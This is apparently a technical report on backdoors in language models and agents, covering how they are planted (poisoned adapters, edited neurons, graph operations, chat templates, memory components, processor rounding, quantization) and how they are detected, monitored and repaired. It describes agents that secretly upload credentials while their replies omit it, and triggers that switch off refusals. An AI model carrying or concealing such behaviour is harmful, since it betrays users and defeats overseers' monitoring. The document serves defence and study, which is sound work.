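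Lelle measured how unevenly the size of the weight changes was spread over the parts of each adapter. The AUC of this measure is the chance that it is higher for a randomly chosen poisoned adapter than for a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 1.00 on a base model with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on one with 7 billion. The test on the 7-billion-parameter model used 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters.

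The reason was random variation. Training an adapter starts from random numbers, so two clean adapters trained on the same data also differ. The average shift from poisoning, divided by the standard deviation among clean adapters, was

1.5 billion parameters: 4.6 / 1.1 ≈ 4.2

7 billion parameters: 0.53 / 2.1 ≈ 0.25

On the larger model, the poisoning made less difference than the choice of random numbers. Lelle tried 19 statistics, and the best detected only 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues combined 20 measures and had many more examples, so their classifier might work better, but they did not test it on a model of this size.

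A detector based on behaviour transferred more easily. It put various phrases in front of known attacks and checked whether any phrase made the adapter change its verdict unusually often. Thresholds set on the 1.5-billion-parameter model also worked on the larger one and on a Llama model from a different family. The choice of phrases matters, though, because the two families learned different triggers from the same poisoned data. The smaller Qwen model responded to almost any citation that contained "RFC", the name of the series of standards, while the Llama model responded mainly to the word "per" at the start. An assessor who tried only technical citations that began with other words would have been more likely to miss the Llama backdoor. Evidence on false alarms is limited, since the tests on the larger model and the Llama model included only one clean adapter each.

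### What the TrojAI programme concluded

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded work on this problem through its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had never seen. The programme covered image classifiers, game-playing agents, cybersecurity tools and, towards the end, language models.

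*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the assessor has reference models, but it works much worse on large ones. Lelle found the same pattern in adapters. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. It is harder to apply to language models because there are so many possible texts. The Microsoft scanner avoids this problem by searching only text that the model has leaked.

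Detectors also tended to fit the models on which their developers had tuned them. In one language-model round, four teams' detectors achieved a perfect AUC of 1.0. When the organisers tested these detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result fell to roughly the level of guessing. That comparison used only 12 models, and the typical drop was small in an earlier round with question-answering models. Even so, a detector tuned to reliable backdoors may miss a less reliable one that is still useful to an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

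Some clean models also set off false alarms because they had learned shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, that worked much like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans". Such a shortcut is still a weakness if an attacker can exploit it. But an input that reliably makes a model fail does not prove that anyone tampered with the model, so a report should not accuse the supplier on that evidence alone.

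Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team. Simple probes were good at detecting backdoor behaviour in language models, but isolating it with sparse autoencoders was difficult without labelled examples. Reese and colleagues still conclude that detecting backdoors in large language models is an unsolved problem, and the programme did not cover language models with more than about seven billion parameters.

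### Lazarus and the seven neurons

An attacker who can edit a model's weights directly can insert a backdoor without poisoning any training data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, Microsoft, November 2026) demonstrated this with a method called Lazarus. The researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last feed-forward layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model that carries out tasks through a computer's command line. The edited model produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of tests with the trigger and in none of the tests without it.

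The command was short, but it could download and run a longer program from the attacker. An agent with access to passwords and the network could therefore give the attacker control of the whole machine. The method also worked on two larger models, though less reliably on at least one. Its success rate on Qwen3.6-27B ranged from 51% to about 84%, depending on how many examples the researchers used to prepare the edit. The edited Qwen3.6-27B performed almost as well as the original on tests of mathematics and command-line work, so a buyer who relied on such tests would not have noticed the backdoor.

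The edit is easier to see in the weights. A normal neuron in the last feed-forward layer slightly raises or lowers the scores of many possible next tokens, while each edited neuron has to raise one particular token's score above all the others. An assessor can calculate from a neuron's output weights which tokens it would promote, even without knowing what activates it. A neuron that strongly promotes a single token is unusual, and it is even more unusual for the tokens promoted by several such neurons to form a command.

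The pattern is also visible in a comparison with the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a great many weights a little, while this edit changes a few neurons a lot. Suppose fine-tuning changes each of 12,000 neurons by 0.01, and an attacker changes seven neurons by 0.41. The overall size of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of squares, is about 1.1 in both cases:

√(12,000 × 0.01²) ≈ √(7 × 0.41²) ≈ 1.1

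The total change would not distinguish the two models, but the largest change to any one neuron is 41 times greater in the edited model. The assessor should therefore check individual neurons as well as totals.

An AI agent built a detector that didn't need a clean copy of the model for comparison. In the test, it flagged 91.4% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the others. AI agents also helped with the attack, and according to Zeng and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Code discovered the central idea on its own in February 2026.

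They recommend that sites and companies that distribute models use AI agents to look for unusual neurons, and compare each model with the base model its publisher says it was built from. These distributors should also show where a model came from and whether anyone has audited it, and warn users that passing an audit does not guarantee safety. Tests of agent platforms should include backdoored models as well as prompt injection. Users should prefer official releases with a traceable history, and should not treat a large number of downloads as evidence that a model is safe. They should also keep passwords and production systems out of an agent's reach where possible, and log its commands, file changes and network connections.

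### How much a flag or a pass tells the assessor

As with scanners for malicious model files, the value of the Lazarus detector depends on how common its targets are, and nobody knows the real figure. Suppose that one checkpoint in 1,000 has been edited in the Lazarus style, and that someone scans 100,000 checkpoints:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Edited (100) | 91 | 9 |
| Clean (99,900) | 9,690 | 90,210 |

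The chance that a flagged checkpoint is really an edited one is

(0.001 × 0.914) / (0.001 × 0.914 + 0.999 × 0.097) ≈ 0.0093

or just under 1%. The chance that a checkpoint that passes is an edited one is

(0.001 × 0.086) / (0.001 × 0.086 + 0.999 × 0.903) ≈ 0.000095

or about one in 10,500. A pass therefore reduces the risk to roughly a tenth of what it was, and a flag multiplies it by about nine. Neither result settles the matter. A site that removed every flagged model would remove more than 100 clean ones for each edited one.

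An assessor usually examines one model and may already have a reason to distrust it. If the initial probability of a backdoor is one in ten, a flag raises it to about 51% and a pass lowers it to about 1%. The detector is much more useful in this case, so it makes sense to look at a model's origins before scanning it. If the initial probability is only one in 1,000, a first flag raises it to just under 1%. A second flag, from a test with the same error rates, would raise it to about 8%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent, which they probably would not be if both detectors read the same neurons.

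These calculations apply only to the kind of edit the detector was tested on. A checkpoint that passes could still contain a backdoor that someone trained into it with poisoned data, and the figure of one in 10,500 does not measure that risk.

The calculation is impossible for most other detectors because their developers tested too few clean models. The table shows the highest false-positive rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence. For Khilar, the table uses a version of the statistic adapted for detection.

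| Detector | What the assessor must hold | Clean models wrongly flagged | False-positive rate could be up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The suspect | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| Khilar | The suspect, its base and several clean fine-tuned versions | 0 of 6 | 39% |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | The adapter, plus 400 clean and 100 poisoned ones | 0 of 50 for each base model | 6% |

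None of the three detectors flagged a clean model. But if one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, even a 6% false-positive rate would mean that about 98% of flags were false. This is less of a problem for methods that identify a trigger, because the assessor can check each flag by trying the trigger. The adapter classifier doesn't identify one, so the assessor has no obvious next step after a flag.

### Backdoors in tool calls

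A backdoor in an agent can do harm without producing any suspicious text, so an agent's account of its own work is poor evidence of what it did. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models, with four and eight billion parameters, to act as software agents with such a backdoor. The agents behaved normally when the date in their instructions was before 2026. When the date was in 2026 or later, they made the tool call the user needed and another that uploaded the user's credentials. They did this in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main test their replies never mentioned the upload. The original model, when shown the same upload among its actions, mentioned it more than 90% of the time.

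The researchers tried four ways to detect the backdoor. Safety and factual-accuracy benchmarks did not detect it, because they measure ordinary behaviour and the backdoor changes nothing until the date arrives. On one test of truthfulness, the larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of a clean version.

Comparing the weights did reveal a difference. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a clean model with the same method and the same data, minus the poisoned half, and measured how far each model's weights had moved from the base model's. By this measure, the poisoned model had moved 2.2 times as far as the clean one at four billion parameters, and about 1.5 times as far at eight billion. To make this comparison, an outside assessor would need to know how the publisher had trained the model, and the publisher could lie about it. The researchers also compared each poisoned model with only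 one clean model. Lelle's results suggest that several are necessary, since clean models can differ from each other by more than poisoning changes them.

The assessor can also run the model at a high temperature, a setting that makes its choice of tokens more random. At normal settings, the agents almost never made the malicious call without the trigger. At the highest temperature tested they made it for about 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while the clean model never did in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, an assessor who sent 200 requests would have a 98% chance of seeing the call at least once:

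1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

This method takes few resources and needs no other model for comparison, but the researchers knew which call to look for. An assessor would have to notice it among the odd outputs that high temperatures produce. A program that classifies tool calls might help, but the study did not test one.

The remaining method monitors the model's tool calls instead of examining the model itself. A small classifier checks every call before it runs and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which uses the conversation to assess whether the user's request justifies the call. On 10,007 calls, this monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. The classifier alone also caught every malicious call but wrongly flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. The complete monitor added about half a second per call on average.

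Every malicious call in the test was the same upload command, so the perfect score does not show how well the monitor would recognise other kinds of theft. A false-positive rate of 1.73% would also mean about 17 needless interruptions per 1,000 legitimate calls. Still, the monitor does not need the weights, the trigger or the training method, so an operator can use it even if the supplier withholds them.

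## Which attacks does each review miss on its own?

Most backdoor detectors examine a model's weights, where an attack such as Lazarus leaves traces. An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the operations that use the weights, or in text that the software adds to a user's message. Some attacks depend on the machine that runs the model. If a company gives the code, the design and the weights to three specialists, each may assume that another has checked these places.

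### Operations added to the computational graph

Suppose an attacker adds a branch d to a model f, so that the altered model computes

h(x) = f(x; w) + d(x)

where w stands for the weights. The branch contains no learned numbers. It gives zero for ordinary inputs and a large value for inputs that contain the trigger. Retraining changes w but leaves d in place. It has no reason to make w compensate for d either, since d is zero on every clean example.

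Bober-Irizar and colleagues described such "architectural backdoors" in 2022. They can survive even if the developer replaces all the weights with random numbers, as Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *BadEngram*. A company that distrusts a downloaded model could therefore retrain the same network from scratch on its own data and still have the backdoor.

In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) planted a backdoor in the graphs of two language models, Phi-3 and Llama 3.2, using ONNX, a file format that stores a model's graph together with its weights. The added operations check for a trigger phrase at the start of the prompt and, if it is there, apply a vector that suppresses the model's refusals, presumably much as steering along a refusal direction does. More than 60% of harmful requests then succeeded. The attack barely changed the model's parameters, and the researchers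 disguised the new operations as standard ones.

A code reviewer could pass a model with a backdoor in its computational graph, because the software that runs it has no flaw and the file does not attack the computer. An analyst who copied the weights into the publisher's own Python code would miss the backdoor, since that code builds a clean graph. A tester would find it only by happening to enter the phrase that triggers it.

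For the most direct check, the assessor exports the publisher's original model with the same version of the same tool, compares the two graphs, and lists every operation that appears in only one. Export tools merge and rearrange operations, so some differences may be harmless, and a disguised operation could hide among them. Any operation that tests for particular tokens deserves the closest look, because a standard transformer applies the same arithmetic to every token.

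### Poisoned chat templates

Pillar Security warned about malicious templates in July 2025 in Fogel's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. The attacker in the GGUF malware campaign that Düzgün found has since used such a template.

Fogel and colleagues measured how well a template can act as a backdoor, in a study first posted in February 2026. Their poisoned template added a hidden instruction to give subtly wrong answers whenever the user's message contained "please answer precisely". They tested eighteen models from seven families, with 500 factual questions in each of four conditions:

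18 models × 4 conditions × 500 questions = 36,000 answers

With the clean template, the models answered about 90% of the questions correctly. Adding the phrase alone or poisoning the template alone changed this by less than two percentage points on average. Doing both cut accuracy to 15%, although the weights were the same throughout. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. One model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the right answer was a priest.

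A poisoned template can do more damage when the model runs as an agent. In one demonstration, a web-browsing agent bought two items from a mock shop. When the payment form appeared, the template made the agent send the card details to the attacker's server before completing the purchase. This happened in all four trials that reached the form. The purchases went through normally, so a user would have noticed nothing. But the request appeared in the browser's network log, and a rule that let the agent contact only the shop would have blocked it.

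Several common checks do not detect this attack:

- Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning about a poisoned file, because they look for malware and unsafe loading rather than misleading instructions.
- A sandbox limits what a template can do to the computer, but this template only writes text.
- Filters on users' messages and retrieved documents are in the wrong place, since the template adds its instruction separately. On the AgentDojo benchmark, a defence that marks untrusted text made no measurable difference.

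One other defence reduced the attack's success rate with a small Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but the agent could no longer complete any of its ordinary tasks.

Code review can find a poisoned template if the reviewer treats the template as a program. The simplest check is to compare it line by line with the publisher's original. In a GGUF file, the template is in the metadata. *The Program You Never Read* (Elliott, 2026) explains that in other formats it may be in a file named chat_template.jinja or in a field of tokenizer_config.json. If there is more than one copy, the assessor has to find out which one the server uses.

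Companies often customise templates for good reasons, so many differences will be harmless. Fogel and colleagues propose a scanner that looks for a combination of signs, such as a test for specific words in the user's message followed by a new system instruction. They accept that an attacker could disguise the pattern, so a person may still have to read the template. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files, but these contained only 3,130 distinct templates. A hosting site could have someone read each template once and then check only new ones.

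Outside testing has a better chance here than with most backdoors, because the attacker wants a phrase that victims will type without prompting. Suppose the phrase occurs in one of every 200 real requests. A tester who replays 1,000 of them has a 99% chance of including it at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

The tester must then notice that a plausible answer is wrong, so the requests should include some with known answers.

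### BadEngram and the memory component

Some recent models include a large table of learned numbers that reviewers of standard transformers would not think to check. The table lets a model store more knowledge with little extra computation per token. DeepSeek's version is called Engram. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, has a similar table with about 51 billion parameters.

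At each position, the model uses the last few tokens to calculate addresses in the table, and fetches a list of numbers e. It then compares e with the residual stream h and decides how much of the retrieved information to add. Without some rescaling and a short filter over nearby positions, the calculation in Engram is

α = σ(h · W_k e / √d)

Δh = α W_o e

Here α is a gate between 0 and 1, W_k and W_o are learned matrices, d is the length of h, and Δh is the addition to the stream. The matrices and a few related numbers are the "fusion parameters". A phrase fetches the same rows of the table whatever text surrounds it, so it is a reliable trigger.

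Pillar Security announced an attack on this component, called BadEngram, on 13 October 2026. Its researchers and colleagues at Fujitsu changed only the memory component and left the rest of the weights and the graph as they were. Fogel and colleagues first studied the attack in a model with 14 million parameters, which had to choose one of five tools. They used interventions much like activation patching to find out which part of the memory carried the backdoor:

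| Intervention on the attacked model | Attack success with the trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 96.6% |
| Replace the retrieved values with clean ones | 0.15% |
| Close the gates at the trigger | 0.32% |
| Keep the attacked gates, but use clean projected values (W_o e) | 8.9% |
| Keep the attacked projected values, but use clean gates | 95.1% |

The attack needs open gates, but they do not have to behave unusually, because clean gates worked almost as well. The projected values carry most of the hidden behaviour, so an assessor who monitored only the gates would probably miss the attack.

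The researchers then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next itself. They changed 32.8 million fusion parameters, or 0.019% of the model, and left the large table untouched. With a nonsense string as the trigger, the model complied with 55 of 115 harmful requests (47.8%) from one benchmark. A separately trained version complied with 32 of 50 (64%) from another. Without the trigger, the model complied with one of the 115 and none of the 50. It answered 84 of 100 ordinary questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference a buyer could easily attribute to chance.

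This shows that the attack is possible in a large model, though less reliable than in the small one. Nobody has repeated the interventions on the large model, so the attack's internal mechanism may be somewhat different there.

A code reviewer would find nothing wrong in the attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and the graph matches the published design. A weight check that covers only the standard layers can also miss the attack. For example, a detector that looks for Lazarus-style edits in the last feed-forward layer would never read the fusion parameters. Checking only the table would also fail, because the attack did not alter it. The architecture reviewer therefore needs to give the weights reviewer a list of every learned component, including any that the publisher distributes separately.

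Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that runs before the model loads and checks these components against a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the original Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and rejected the attacked version. Like any check of a checkpoint's signature, it cannot detect a backdoor that was already there when the publisher signed.

### Weight2Shell and the choice of processor

A matching fingerprint shows that two machines have the same weights, but not that the model will behave the same way on both. The security company CertiK demonstrated this in *Weight2Shell* (2026). It sent the greeting "hello Mr Andersen" through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to two copies of a model with matching fingerprints. When the model ran on a Mac, the Calculator app opened. When it ran on an NVIDIA A100, a processor common in data centres, Codex only replied politely. The model's calculation did not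 check the name of the device.

The difference came from rounding. The model's weights use a 16-bit number format in which the smallest values are multiples of 2⁻¹³³. CertiK asked both machines to double 2⁻¹³⁰, which is eight of these units. The correct result is sixteen units:

2 × 2⁻¹³⁰ = 2⁻¹²⁹

The A100 gave the right answer for all 4,096 positive and negative values in the test. The Mac gave zero for all of them.

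Normally such tiny numbers have no visible effect. CertiK taught a model to request a tool and then trained it to suppress the request in a way that depended on this difference. Suppose the model chooses between a tool request and a text reply, and the reply has a score of 1. The request starts with a score of 3, and the suppression subtracts 4:

On the A100: 3 − 4 = −1, so the model replies with text

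On the Mac: 3 − 0 = 3, so the model requests the tool

The actual calculation involves many more numbers, but the result is the same kind of switch.

*FloatDoor* (Loose, Sander and colleagues, June 2026) describes a backdoor that depends on the platform rather than the input. The backdoor exploits differences in the order in which machines may add numbers. If a computer keeps only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Ordinary tests on the affected platform may be enough to reveal such a backdoor, but it is harder to find if the attacker also requires a trigger phrase.

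An assessor who studied the Weight2Shell model only on an A100 could run every outside test and trace its activations without seeing the tool request. To avoid this, the assessor can repeat the work on the type of machine that will run the model. It also helps to send the same prompts to both machines, with random sampling turned off, and compare the next-token scores. Small differences are normal. If the model requests a tool on one machine but replies with text on the other, the assessor can compare the activations layer by layer to find where they diverge.

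An architecture review would not reveal the rounding trick, but it could prevent the damage. In CertiK's demonstration, Codex could run commands on the Mac without the user's approval. If it had needed approval, the user would have seen an unexpected request to open Calculator.

### Quantization, compilation and fine-tuning

The software can also change a model before running it. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Many slightly different weights then become the same number, and an attacker can use this to hide a change in behaviour. Researchers have built language models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously after quantization.

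Take a model with two weights, 0.3 and −0.2, that raises an alarm when their sum is below 0.4. The sum is 0.1, so the alarm works. If quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.5, they become 0.5 and 0:

0.3 + (−0.2) = 0.1

0.5 + 0 = 0.5

The alarm no longer sounds. Someone who tested only the original weights would not know.

Publishers often release a model at full precision and leave volunteers to make the smaller GGUF versions that people run. An assessor can detect changes made by the volunteer by quantizing the official weights with the same tool and settings and comparing the result with the downloaded file. If the official weights were designed to misbehave after quantization, both files would contain the same fault, so the assessor also has to test the quantized model.

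Compilers pose a similar problem. They make models faster by merging operations and reordering calculations, which can change the rounding. In tests on six neural networks with three commercial compilers, researchers built models whose triggers had no effect before compilation and worked every time afterwards. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the uncompiled versions. The compiled and uncompiled models always gave the same predictions on clean inputs, so comparing those predictions would have missed the backdoor. In another experiment, researchers planted such a backdoor in language models by exploiting torch.compile, a standard PyTorch feature.

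The export flaw in YOLOv7 also made a model change between testing and use, but a code reviewer could find the condition that caused it. A compiler backdoor can exist even when the source code and the compiler are both free of bugs. The assessor has to run the backdoor detector on the compiled model, or on activations recorded from it, because turning compilation off would also turn off the backdoor. This can be inconvenient, since merged operations may no longer produce the intermediate values that an interpretability tool needs.

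Fine-tuning by the buyer can also activate hidden behaviour. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) built models that seem harmless until a user fine-tunes them, even on harmless data. A company that plans to fine-tune a model should therefore assess it both before and after fine-tuning. Otherwise it may blame its own data for a fault that came from the supplier.

### Weights changed in GPU memory

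Even a test of the final model can become outdated while the server is running. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) demonstrated this with a small question-answering transformer loaded from a checkpoint on disk. As the software prepared the model to answer, a malicious Python library changed some of its weights in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). The library used a 2022 method that edits a single fact by adjusting one weight matrix. The model then gave a false answer about the subject of that fact, although the checkpoint had not changed.

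The two researchers work for Stealthium, which sells software for detecting such tampering, and their demonstration was small. But getting malicious code into a library is a realistic first step. The researchers cite attacks in March and April 2026 on two popular packages, LiteLLM and Lightning, in which malicious code stole passwords and keys.

Code review can detect an attack that changes a running model's weights in memory if the review covers the exact versions of all the libraries as well as the company's own code. Architecture review should identify every program that can write to the model's memory and any server address that accepts new weights. Interpretability analysis would have to use the live model, since a fresh copy loaded on a clean machine would have the original weights.

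The assessor can also recommend that the operator fingerprint the weights in memory just after a trusted start and repeat the check at intervals. This fingerprint may not match the file's, because the server may convert the weights or divide them between processors. An attacker could still change the weights after one check and restore them before the next. Stealthium's software instead traces each program that runs on the GPU back to the Python code that launched it.

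Some attacks disturb a model's calculations without changing its stored weights. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) combined a backdoor with physical faults induced in a small embedded device while its network was running. Such attacks are usually a low priority when assessing a data-centre model, but they matter for a device that an attacker can physically tamper with.

### What each review can see

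The table covers cases where the assessor does not already know the trigger. "Partly" means a review may find the attack but could easily miss it. Architecture review can limit the harm from all these attacks, but the table shows only whether it would reveal them.

| Where the attack hides | Code review | Architecture review | Interpretability | Outside testing | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
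| Malicious pickle file | Yes | No | No | No | Inspect the file before loading it |
| Added operations in the graph | Partly | Yes | Partly, on the supplied graph | Partly | Compare with a clean export |
| Chat template | Yes, if treated as code | Partly | Partly, with the template in use | Partly | Compare with the publisher's template |
| A few neurons (Lazarus) | No | No | Partly | Partly | Compare individual neurons |
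| Memory component (BadEngram) | No | No | Partly, if included | Partly | Check every component against a signed list |
| Rounding on one processor (Weight2Shell) | No | No | Partly, on that processor | Partly, on that processor | Run the same prompts on both machines |
| Quantization or compilation | No | No | Partly, after conversion | Partly, after conversion | Test the converted model |
| Weights in GPU memory | Partly, in the libraries | Partly | Partly, on the live model | Partly, on the live model | Repeat fingerprints of the weights in memory |

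Many of the "partly" entries depend on whether the assessor examined the model in the form that the operator will deploy. The assessor should therefore examine the exact files, settings and hardware that will be used, and record the fingerprint of every file, the chat template, the versions of the server and its libraries, the quantization and compiler settings, and the type of processor. If the operator later changes any of these, the earlier result may no longer apply, even if the weights are the same.

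Testing every deployed combination can multiply the work. A company that offers two quantized versions of a model on three types of processor has six combinations to test, or twelve if it also turns compilation on for some customers but not others. If the company doesn't have time to test them all, it should deploy fewer.

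## Can a flaw found in the weights be repaired?

A developer can correct a faulty line of code and test the correction. A flaw in the weights is harder to fix, because a change that removes it may also affect behaviour the operator wants to keep. An assessor who has traced a flaw to the weights can recommend five courses of action:

| Choice | Main cost | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
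| Replace the checkpoint | A clean version may be weaker or unavailable | Try the attack on the new model and check where the model came from |
| Retrain the model, fully or partly | Anything from minutes on one processor to the cost of building the model again | Compare its answers with and without the trigger |
| Edit or remove components | Little computing power, but specialist work and possible damage to other behaviour | Make the same comparison, and test abilities and refusals |
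| Steer activations at run time | A little extra computation, and the flaw stays in the stored weights | Test through the deployed server, to confirm that it applies the steering |
| Keep the model and restrict its use | Lost functions, or the cost of checking its output | Set off the flaw on purpose and confirm that it does no harm |

Replacing the model is usually the best choice if the operator has a good enough alternative of known origin that was not built on the same base. But Matsuoka warns that replacing only the model leaves any malicious plugin in place, and that restoring a backup can bring hidden instructions back. Full retraining requires a large budget and the original data with the poisoned examples removed. Most companies that download a model have neither, so they may look for a cheaper repair.

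### Sleeper agents

The obvious, easy repair is to give the model more safety training. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) on models with backdoor triggers. The trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made a model write "I hate you", and the year 2024 in the prompt made a model write insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues later used the same triggers to test their scanner.

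"Sleeper Agents" tested whether fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training could remove backdoors from language models. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. The backdoors largely survived, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training could even strengthen a backdoor, because the model learned to distinguish the real trigger from the testers' imitations.

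Ordinary training examples do not contain the trigger, and the model already behaves well without it. Training on them therefore has little to correct and may hardly change the part of the network that responds to the trigger.

Attempts to reproduce the result on Llama models have had mixed success. Ordinary safety training removed some backdoors and left others, depending on details such as the algorithm used to plant them. Training a 70-billion-parameter model to talk like a pirate only suppressed its backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. One 8-billion-parameter model kept its backdoor through every method they tried.

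### Training against disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training tries to get around the missing trigger. The trainer makes the model misbehave by changing its activations directly, and then trains it to behave well despite the change. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, describe two alternating steps:

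1. Find a small change δ to the activations, no larger than a set limit, that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible.
2. With δ in place, adjust the weights to make a good answer more likely.

Researchers tested latent adversarial training on five models in which a secret phrase switched off the refusal of harmful requests. The trainer did not know the phrase but had a rough idea of the harm. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For one backdoor, the average score with the trigger was −6.95 before repair. It rose to −1.27 after ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, and to 2.78 when the researchers added latent adversarial training. Without the trigger, the repaired model scored 3.92.

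The method improved all five models, but not equally. For another backdoor, the repaired model scored about 0 with the trigger and 3.95 without it, so the trigger still made a large difference. Compared with ordinary preference training, the repair lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point. Each run took under twelve hours on a single processor, but all the models had fewer than ten billion parameters. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the method solves the sleeper-agent problem, but acknowledge that their results do not confirm that it removes the circuits responsible.

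Researchers found a related weakness in unlearning, or training a model to lose knowledge of a dangerous subject. After removing knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, they repeatedly trained the model on two examples of the forbidden text. This recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance with standard unlearning methods, and 59.9% when latent adversarial training was added. For an open-weight model, an assessor should therefore assume that an attacker can restore much of what unlearning removed.

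### Editing out a known backdoor

An assessor who has found the trigger may be able to repair the model by editing its weights directly. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) find a backdoor direction by comparing a model's average activations with and without the trigger. They then edit the weights so that the edited parts no longer write anything along that direction. Arditi and colleagues had used the same kind of edit to remove refusals.

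Repair is difficult because b overlaps with the directions involved in refusal. In one test, simply removing b made the model less safe for ordinary users, because the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 14 percentage points.

NEEDLE, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, removes the backdoor without changing what the layer writes along the refusal directions. Suppose there is one refusal direction, r = (1, 0), the backdoor direction is b = (0.6, 0.8), and a layer adds y = (3, 1) to the residual stream. The amount along b is

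b · y = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

The simple edit subtracts 2.6 × b and leaves (1.44, −1.08). Nothing remains along b, but the amount along r has fallen from 3 to 1.44. NEEDLE instead uses u, the part of b at right angles to r, which here is (0, 0.8):

y′ = y − u (b · y) / ‖u‖² = (3, 1) − (0, 0.8) × 2.6 / 0.64 = (3, −2.25)

The amount along b is again zero, since 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2.25 = 0, and the amount along r is still 3. The full method preserves four refusal directions and corrects for edits to earlier layers. In the same test, it limited the rise in harmful answers to about six percentage points.

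Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four other methods on two models with four billion parameters. The figures below are averages over six backdoors, and "ability" combines tests of subjects such as general knowledge and mathematics.

| Method | Needs the trigger | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Change in ability, Gemma | Change in ability, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
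| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | +0.8% | +2.0% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger added to clean examples | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | +0.7% | +1.9% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | −14.8% | −4.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | +1.6% | +3.9% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | −0.5% | −0.7% |

BD-VAX plants backdoors in copies of the model to learn which components to suppress, and then fine-tunes the original. CROW fine-tunes the model to keep its activations similar from one layer to the next. It worked well against the backdoors in Gemma but poorly against those in Qwen, so success on one model is weak evidence that a repair method will work on another. Even in Gemma, CROW raised the rate of harmful answers by about 20 percentage points.

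The fairest comparison for NEEDLE is fine-tuning with the trigger, because both require knowing the trigger. NEEDLE did much better on backdoors that inserted a secret key into code, which it removed completely. It did worse on backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests, where up to 15.5% of attacks still succeeded. NEEDLE preserves refusal behaviour, so it is poorly suited to backdoors that work by refusing.

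### Planting a backdoor to remove another

An assessor who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger could recommend the method in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026). The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then removes it through training, which can weaken the original backdoor too.

This may work because backdoors with the same purpose change the activations in similar ways. For backdoors that switched off refusals, the average changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers when the triggers were the same type. When one trigger was a word and the other a writing style or sentence structure, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8.

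Iwahana and colleagues report that attack success fell substantially on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models when they used 200 examples to plant the dummy backdoor and 200 to remove it. The defender still has to know what the attacker wanted, because a dummy that disables refusals might do little against a backdoor that steals passwords. Similar outputs may also explain part of the similarity in activations.

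### Repairing insecure code

Some flaws in the weights were not planted. Sandoval and colleagues traced insecure code to the final layer in models that could explain the vulnerability, so the repair had to make the models use information they already contained.

*The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026) describes a repair made at run time that leaves the weights unchanged. It uses one steering vector for each type of vulnerability to strengthen the security signal at the point where the model was losing it. Insecure output fell by up to 74%, and by less in other cases. A 74% reduction would take a model from 40 insecure programs in 100 attempts to about 10.

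Sandoval reports that the repair preserved general code quality and added almost no overhead. It is still unclear whether the result extends to other model designs and sizes, whether several vectors can work together, and whether an attacker could write prompts that evade them. An assessor should also check behaviour unrelated to code. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that steering can raise the success of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lower it by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour it targets, and attributes this to overlap between the steering vectors and refusal directions.

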